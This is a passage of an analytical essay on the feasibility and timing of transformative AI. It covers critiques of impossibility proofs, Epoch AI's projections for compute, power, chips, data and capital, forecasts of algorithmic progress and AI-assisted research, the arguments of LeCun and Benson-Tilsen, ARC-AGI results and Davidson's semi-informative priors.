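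Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like until someone tests them rigorously.

Their conclusion requires D to be the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. The proof shows that every learning method fails on some distribution. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is such a distribution, and it has a lot of structure that a learner could exploit, such as the rules of chess reflected in a record of human chess moves.

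Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no fact about people, so it would work just as well if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. Yet computers have been able to classify those photographs well for more than a decade. The same steps would also lead to the false conclusion that no machine can learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

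The flaw also undermines the claim that the theorem sets a lower bound on the real difficulty because Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Her perfect data make her task easier than an engineer's, but she must also cope with every possible D, which makes it harder, so the theorem gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the difficulty engineers face.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. No bias helps on every problem, but a well-chosen one can make a given problem easy, as the design of image-recognition networks did for photographs. Someone could instead point out that people can carry out algorithms, and that some algorithms scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody could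 learn them from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the written steps might be part of the data, which would make learning easier.

He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is learnable, and nobody else has proved it. Children offer some evidence that it is, since each comes to behave like a human after limited experience. But they start with biases that evolution supplied, so they show only that the right starting point can make the task manageable, which leaves open whether a machine could do it from data alone.

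Even a repaired theorem would apply only to someone who has only samples of people's behaviour to work from. A neuroscientist who scanned a brain would have other information, as would a program that learned mathematics by checking its own proofs. Such a program could transform science without behaving much like a person. The theorem would then rule out only one method, like the proof that a circle cannot be squared with compass and straightedge.

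### Consciousness and capability

In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he matches the characters against the rules to produce replies that a native speaker would accept as fluent, without understanding any of it. Searle concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either, however well it performs.

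Whether or not this conclusion is right, the story assumes that the replies are fluent. If the man in the room passed out instructions in Chinese for curing a disease, the cure would work even if he didn't understand them. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so an unconscious machine could qualify. Chalmers sets the dispute aside on similar grounds, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

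A critic who argues that machines cannot be capable because they cannot be conscious must also assume that some important task cannot be done by any means without consciousness. Chalmers allows that consciousness may play a causal part in human behaviour, but he sees little reason to think that no machine could emulate that part. A critic who insists that no machine could is close to the strong dualism described above and needs evidence for that claim.

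### Possibility without a price or a date

Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. Their theorem may not apply to human behaviour, but they are right that something possible can still be out of practical reach. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a finished general intelligence need not use much power. But the brain's existence doesn't show how much computing, data or ingenuity people would need to design such an intelligence. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an unknown amount of luck to produce the brain. Engineers might need far less of both, or they might not find a practical method for centuries.

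The human brain is an existence proof for human-level intelligence, but the range of predicted dates shows how little it constrains when AI will reach that level. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted a machine more intelligent than any human by 2000. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge expected one between 2005 and 2030, and in 2005 Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers, writing in 2010, said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Kurzweil based his date on when computers could emulate a whole brain, whereas Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

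## Computing power, electricity, data and money

Kurzweil expected computers to reach human level by emulating a brain, but developers have instead used computing power to train models by adjusting billions of internal numbers until they predict their training data well. Larger models trained with more computation have generally performed better. AI advances fundamentally because developers use more computation to train and run models, according to *AI in 2030*, a report by the research institute Epoch AI.

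Premise (2), that people will overcome the practical obstacles, therefore depends partly on the supply of chips, electricity, training data and capital. A shortage of any of these would limit the size of the next training run, the number of experiments researchers can do and the number of copies of a finished model a company can run, though existing systems would keep working.

### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

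The usual starting point is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024), which measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone use at its peak, which doubled each year. If fourfold growth continued, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

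Epoch AI then estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Electricity, linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million times |
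| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The institute concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electricity would be the first limit reached, followed by chips. But the low estimates for electricity, chips and data are all below that figure, so the estimates always allowed for a slowdown before 2030. They also cover only what developers could build, not whether anyone would pay for it.

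Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. A model works through its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time because the chips have to exchange results. Larger batches help only up to a point, so beyond some size a developer can't shorten a run by adding chips. If runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach the low end of the latency range around 2032. Better wiring between chips, or training methods that tolerate larger batches, could raise the limit.

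Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how well the fourfold trend has held. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that little data exists on the training computation of models released since 2024. The evidence for 2026 therefore comes mostly from the inputs themselves.

### Frictions and blockers

A report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, distinguishes frictions, which slow progress without halting it, from blockers, which cause a plateau lasting a number of years or more. Both can be practical obstacles, since even a long plateau may end. The report is about progress from AGI to superintelligence, but developers need the same inputs to reach AGI in the first place. It lists seven possible bottlenecks:

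| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good new training data runs short | Artificial data, simulations, methods that need less data |
| Resource demand | Investment, chips, energy and sites can't keep up | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods can't reach AGI | New or extended methods |
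| Harder research | Easy discoveries run out | AI that helps with research |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Many systems working together; learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure superhuman general ability fast enough to guide training | Tests that AI helps to build and mark |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, abuse or public anger lead to limits | Economic and military rivalry |

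Only two of the seven obstacles, the data wall and resource demand, are about inputs. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether any of the seven will slow progress or block it, because that depends on how well the countermeasures work.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are similarly undecided in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They judge that current trends are consistent with continued improvement up to 2030. But they find it plausible that progress will slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

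### Electricity

A large training run keeps thousands of chips working for months, so a developer needs a lot of power at one site, or at several sites with fast connections between them. Epoch AI based its estimate of future demand on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips. The training run drew 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 5,000 times as much computation as Llama. The institute expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would double that saving, and training runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). American power stations produced 477 GW on average in 2023, so the country has enough electricity overall,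 but delivering 6 GW to one customer would be difficult. Even an aluminium smelter uses only about 1 GW.

The institute's central estimate of supply was 8 GW. It expected American data centres to have about 90 GW by 2030, of which 30 GW would be for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single run. The 80% may be too high, because Epoch AI later estimated that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. If a company could use only a third of its power for the run, it would have a little over 3 GW, well short of 6 GW.

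Supply has kept growing, however. The later estimate put American AI data centres at about 5 GW, compared with 3 GW for all of North America at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026. An Epoch AI paper from April 2025 projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in June 2030 if trends continued. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, reporting on that paper, says that companies will probably be able to get the chips and capital but may run short of power.

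Developers can afford to build more power stations. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Builders can finish gas and solar plants in under two years, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Transmission lines take longer, about ten years, and new plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Local opposition can also stop a project. If demand outruns construction, the evidence points to a slowdown rather than a stop, because engineers already know how to build the plants and transmission lines needed.

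### Chips

A developer with too few chips has to train a smaller model or train for longer. Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time. If one company can obtain at most a fifth of the supply, the total supply would have to be about 100 million. Forecasters expected Nvidia to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024.

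High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a finished chip, limited the production of AI chips. There was no shortage of the silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut chips, since the H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year as manufacturers expanded memory and packaging. Its middle estimate left enough chips for a single training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and devoting all of TSMC's most advanced capacity to AI chips could make the largest possible run about ten times bigger.

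Production has grown greatly since then. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, which matches the high forecast for Nvidia's H100 shipments in all of 2024. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023.

The supply of chips is growing too slowly to sustain fourfold annual growth in training runs for long. The largest runs can outgrow that supply only if they use a rising share of it, last longer or use each chip more efficiently. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they relied on a rising share alone, it would have to grow 1.6-fold a year and would reach the entire world supply by about 2028. They also need chips to serve their customers, whose demand appears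 to be growing much faster than supply. Without faster chip production or more efficient use, growth in training computation will have to fall towards 2.5-fold a year. Even at that rate, the largest runs would grow almost 100-fold in five years.

### Training data

Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data together, because making a model larger helps less if it has too little data to learn from. Multiplying both by 30 takes about 900 times as much computation. If the amount of data stops growing, extra computing power becomes less useful.

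The largest known datasets in 2024 contained about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens and will grow by only 50% by 2030. All of that text would support a training run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the fourfold trend would reach in about five years. Images and video might triple the usable data, which would allow runs about ten times larger.

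Developers can also have AI produce its own training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a model can write thousands of programs, and the developer can keep only those that pass a test. Epoch AI estimated that generating the data for a training run this way might take about as much computation as the run itself. DeepMind had already used roughly 100 times as much computation to simulate games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero as to train the program. But models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse.

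By 2026 this was common practice. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often on artificial tasks, have started to use as much computation as the initial training on human data, which had been the largest use, or even more. They expect data to slow progress rather than stop it if developers can generate data about as fast as computing power grows.

The evidence does not point to a stop or a slowdown in mathematics and programming. Evidence of continued progress is weaker for work that nobody can check quickly, such as judging whether a research programme is worthwhile. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a lack of data may hold back these broader abilities even while AI improves rapidly at narrow tasks with clear answers. Transformative AI may need the broader abilities too, so slower progress towards it is a real possibility.

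### Capital

Companies need capital to buy the other inputs. In 2024 Epoch AI thought reaching its projected scale would take hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. According to the April 2025 projection, the leading supercomputer of 2030 would cost $200 billion.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

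The size of the economy limits how much can be invested in AI. In late 2026, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year. If that spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would pass $10 trillion a year by late 2030, roughly a third of what the American economy now produces annually. Spending growth will therefore have to slow within a few years unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

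It could slow sooner. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, Cunningham and colleagues report, but outside investors, who expect AI to earn far more later, still fund most of the companies' spending. That spending could fall suddenly if investors lost confidence, but if AI earns what they hope, the revenue will pay for more chips and data.

Progress would continue even if investment stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. They conclude that the cost of running a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Of the four inputs, money gives the strongest reason to expect progress to slow, but it does not give reason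 to expect progress to stop.

### The next thousandfold increase

If training computation grew 5-fold a year, the top of the 4- to 5-fold range that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the years since 2010, a 1,000-fold increase would take about 4 years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, roughly what cheaper hardware would provide if spending stayed flat, the same increase would take about 17 years.

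Better algorithms would shorten both times. If they tripled the value of each FLOP every year, effective computation would grow 15-fold a year before the slowdown and 4.5-fold after it. A 1,000-fold increase would take about 2.6 years at the first rate and 4.6 at the second, so the slowdown would add only about two years.

But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as growth in computing power, algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold a year, and the 1,000-fold increase would take about 10 years instead of 4.6. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress relies on computing power.

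### A model of the delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that it depends entirely on computing power. They measure AI's abilities by its time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. A time horizon of one hour at 50% reliability means that an AI agent succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

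The model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(AC),

where Y is the time horizon, C is training computation and A measures how efficiently algorithms use it. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

Here E is the computing power spent on experiments. The positive number λ sets how much progress speeds up as E increases, and the positive number β sets how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as algorithms improve.

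When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total computing power. Both the time horizon and computing power grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive

growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total computing power,

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training computation rises by 1%. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

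A partial test compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of computation. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with computation in roughly a straight line, as the theoretical model predicts, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest amounts of computation. This result supports the first equation but doesn't test the second, because the comparison doesn't vary the computing power spent on experiments.

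The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its computing power will grow at close to the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then manage one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones face longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

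If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays would be longer, with one-week tasks at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of two. But the dates start from the 2025 trend, so faster progress before the slowdown would bring all of them forward. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

Their assumption about experiments matters most. When they added human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress, halving the growth of computing power still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But the model deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over the research and improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips.

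### Whether AI research can make up for scarce chips

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress even if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

Suppose researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient. This would raise a model's score on the index by an estimated 0.065 points, and the better model would then help with research. If each additional point increased research effort by about 15%, the extra 0.065 points would increase it by about 1%. Past data suggest that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, so the first gain would lead to another of about the same size. The gains would grow with each round if a point increased research effort by more than about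 15%, and shrink if it increased effort by less.

The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude made them four times as productive after Claude's score had risen by 16 points, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

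Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful in research. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth shows how much OpenAI values the agents' work, but also that the agents compete with experiments for chips.

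The strongest evidence against an acceleration is that research needs so much computing power. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them on. Some algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little training computation to make use of them, so a fixed supply of chips eventually halts progress.

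They also cite a METR survey from August 2025 that asked whether the growth of effective computation would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are forecasters with exceptional records.

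## Missing ideas and the record of predicted limits

If present methods lack an essential idea, more chips and data will not be enough, so premise (2) also depends on whether researchers will find the missing ideas. Developers build most leading AI systems around large language models. The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that this approach can reach human-level intelligence. So does Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on making AI safe and now promotes research on human genetic enhancement. Neither thinks that human-level machines are impossible, so both are describing a practical obstacle.

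### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun won the Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks that recognize images. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models, so he has a financial stake in whether he is right, as do the companies he criticizes.

Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a world model, a system that predicts the state of the world after a given action. A machine with a world model could plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the best. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their own actions.

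LeCun argues that text cannot fill this gap, and that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is up to about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes.

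The two totals are about equal, so the calculation doesn't show that text contains too little data. LeCun has to rely on the claim that text is the wrong kind of data. Children born blind get almost nothing through the optic nerve and still develop full human intelligence, so the amount of visual data can't be decisive, though these children do explore the world by touch and movement. His conclusion also applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers now add images, video and trial-and-error tasks.

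LeCun has another reason to think that language is the easy part. A language model chooses its next word from a fixed list, so it can assign a probability to every option, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes LeCun's own design, JEPA, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings and predicts how that representation will change instead of predicting every detail.

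LeCun also complains that models stop learning once people start using them. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) lists three abilities that animals have and current AI lacks: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. Human experts now do all three for the models. The researchers propose a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that directs them. Each part needs the others to work before it can learn properly, so they suggest imitating evolution by simulating whole lifetimes of learning and keeping the starting settings that work best. That could take millions of simulated lifetimes, and they think broad, fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

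They acknowledge that some recent systems adapt while in use, but call them minor variations on a rigid design. Companies also release new models every few months, so AI as a whole keeps learning even if each model doesn't. LeCun himself accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. Those skills alone may be enough to make AI transformative.

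### Benson-Tilsen's case and the replies

In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen (2026) argues against being more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He distinguishes fluid intelligence, the ability to work out new things, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills already worked out. He thinks people produced this knowledge and wrote much of it down, and AI systems mostly copied it, so their rapid improvement is weak evidence that they have much fluid intelligence. He accepts that trial-and-error training, better supporting software and the speed of computers also contributed.

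He thinks something is missing because AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing, and because they produce few good new concepts. As an example, he argued in a 2025 debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, that children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and then attach the word to it, whereas language models do not learn this way. He also thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them through an enormously long and varied search, while people have found only a few.

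Demski replied that AI companies change their methods when the old ones stop working. A model that only imitates text is limited by the quality of that text. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit towards people's ability to recognize a good answer. In 2024 it added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, which raised the limit further. Demski expected more such changes.

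He also doubted that the need for so many examples is fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. They matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by adjusting the models' design and repeating the data. This shows that developers can reduce the inefficiency, though GPT-2 was a weak model and a child learns much more than language in the same years.

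Demski conceded that the models of the time failed on his questions about advanced mathematics not covered in textbooks, and that their proofs of new theorems hid basic errors. That description is now out of date in general, because AI has since solved long-standing mathematical problems. Someone who agrees with Benson-Tilsen could reply that a proof may combine known concepts without adding a new one. If so, machines can do a lot of original science without the missing ability. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen allows that AI could be transformative without being AGI as he defines it.

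One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's 2026 article argued that slow learners might be enough. The commenter suggested that by about 2031 models could write training tasks to fill the gaps in their own skills, and so build their successors without human help. Each new skill would take as long as training a new model, but the process could eventually learn anything that humanity could. Benson-Tilsen found parts of this plausible. He thought calling the process AGI would be a bit like calling evolution AGI, though he expected it to be much faster than evolution. For transformative AI, the speed of the process matters more than whether it is called AGI, and neither of them had a way to estimate the speed.

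### Learning unfamiliar tasks

The ARC-AGI tests provide the most direct evidence on whether AI can learn something new. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. At least two members of a human test panel solved each one within two attempts.

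The ARC-AGI-3 test, from March 2026, uses small video games without instructions. Players have to learn what the controls do and how to win by playing. This partly requires predicting the results of actions, which LeCun says language models can't do. It also requires pursuing a goal over many steps, and a commenter on *Do confident short timelines make sense?* had called agency a greater weakness of language models than creativity. People can solve every game, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

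| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best reasoning models | Single digits | Unpublished puzzles, two attempts |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Unpublished puzzles, two attempts |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Unpublished games |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Unpublished games |
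| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Unpublished games, Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Unpublished games, Provider Adapter harness |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores for Astra, each from a different harness. It treats the Standard harness's score, 62.7%, as the fair one for comparing models, because that harness favours no company. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what information the model keeps available as it works. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so the gap between them comes from the software, not progress over time.

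Even the lower score is strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't learn an unfamiliar task by acting. It is weaker evidence about the physical world, because the games have simple screens and few possible moves, while a robot in a kitchen has to handle slippery objects and unexpected people. Developers can also train their models on similar games once a test is public. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

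### Two older predictions

Results like these encourage people to argue by induction that today's limits will fall, because machines have repeatedly done things that critics said they could not. In the 2025 debate, Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies this induction. Two famous criticisms of AI show how a real limit can still be a poor basis for a forecast.

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that such networks cannot do certain simple tasks.

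The best-known example is answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The answer must be no when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative. It must be yes when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

More data or computing power cannot overcome the limit this proof establishes, but the proof applies only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Adding a second layer solves the problem. In 1969 researchers lacked a good way to train a second layer, and Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would lead nowhere, though they called the question important. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that multilayer networks could be trained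 by backpropagation, which works backwards from the errors in a network's output to calculate how to change each weight. Paul Werbos had proposed using it for neural networks in the 1970s, so the 17-year wait was partly due to neglect. Today's language models have many layers and learn by backpropagation.

In the 1960s most AI researchers wrote programs that followed explicit rules. Hubert Dreyfus, in a 1965 report and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. He thought they learn to see what matters in a situation through practice and having a body, and that nobody could write down all the background knowledge this requires. He was right about the limits of hand-written rules. The Cyc project, for example, began entering common-sense knowledge by hand in 1984 and never produced general intelligence.

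He was less successful at predicting what machines would do. He had mocked the weakness of chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion, mainly by searching far more positions than any person could. Language models have since acquired much of the background knowledge he described, without a body and without anyone writing the rules. But people who expected rule-based programs to succeed with more work were also wrong, since much of the later progress came from a change of method.

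### Does the induction hold?

Passing a test shows that a machine can do that task under those conditions. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Modern systems are far more general, and a single model can write software, solve mathematical problems and learn simple games. But test designers choose tasks that current systems fail, which partly explains why scores start near zero. A steep rise afterwards is weak evidence of ability on tasks that nobody has turned into a test.

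The induction also looks better if people forget the predictions of progress that failed. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person could. LeCun mentioned this gap and the absence of household robots at a conference in July 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He has pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

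LeCun draws the opposite lesson from the same history. At Brown he said that for 70 years AI had "always been much harder than we thought", and that within five years researchers may at best be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. The two lessons are compatible, because critics have often been wrong about whether machines would do something, while enthusiasts have often misjudged when it would happen.

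Predictions of a slowdown can fail as well. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a "Plateau" scenario that starts in mid-2025. In it, good training data runs short, agents fail to generalize, investment dries up, and progress has levelled off further by late 2026. The scenario correctly has programmers routinely using AI agents by mid-2026. But AI companies' spending on computing kept growing quickly into the third quarter of 2026, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply that summer. The plateau was one of five scenarios, not a forecast, so its failure is evidence only against an early stall caused by those problems.

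Success with one approach is poor evidence that a limit will fall if overcoming it requires a different approach. Larger single-layer perceptrons could do more tasks, but making them larger would never have let them do the one that Minsky and Papert proved impossible. The first ARC-AGI test is a milder example. From 2020 to 2024, the best score by a plain language model rose only from 0% to about 5%, although the models grew enormously. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, scored about 76%. That training was the missing idea, and it fitted into the existing approach and arrived within a few years.

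Nobody knows whether the abilities that LeCun and Benson-Tilsen describe need a change of that size or one as large as the move from written rules to neural networks. Demski points out that AI developers can try again after each failure. This makes them more likely to find the idea eventually if they keep looking, but we can't infer from it how long they will take.

### Estimating the wait for an unknown idea

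Nobody can list the steps towards an idea that nobody has had, but a forecaster can ask how long people have been looking for it and how long similar searches have taken. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has learned only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

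The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for that chance. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. The chance of failure in all 16 years up to the end of 2036 is

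65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson considers this far too high, because the rule also implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaces the initial 50% with a lower "first-trial probability" of 1/N. In the version he prefers, after *n* failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n). If N is 300, the chance in 2021 is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

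To choose N, Davidson looks at how long other hard problems took. Eleven ambitious goals that scientists achieved took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out goals that nobody reached. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. He calls all of this evidence fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central guess.

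The forecaster must also decide when the search began. Davidson prefers 1956, but he also tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable; 1945, the date of the first digital computer; and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent thought in symbols. He includes 5000 BC because people have arguably always tried to automate their work. The table gives the resulting chance of AGI by 2036 for four first-trial probabilities, from 1/50 to 1/1000.

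| Start of the search | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
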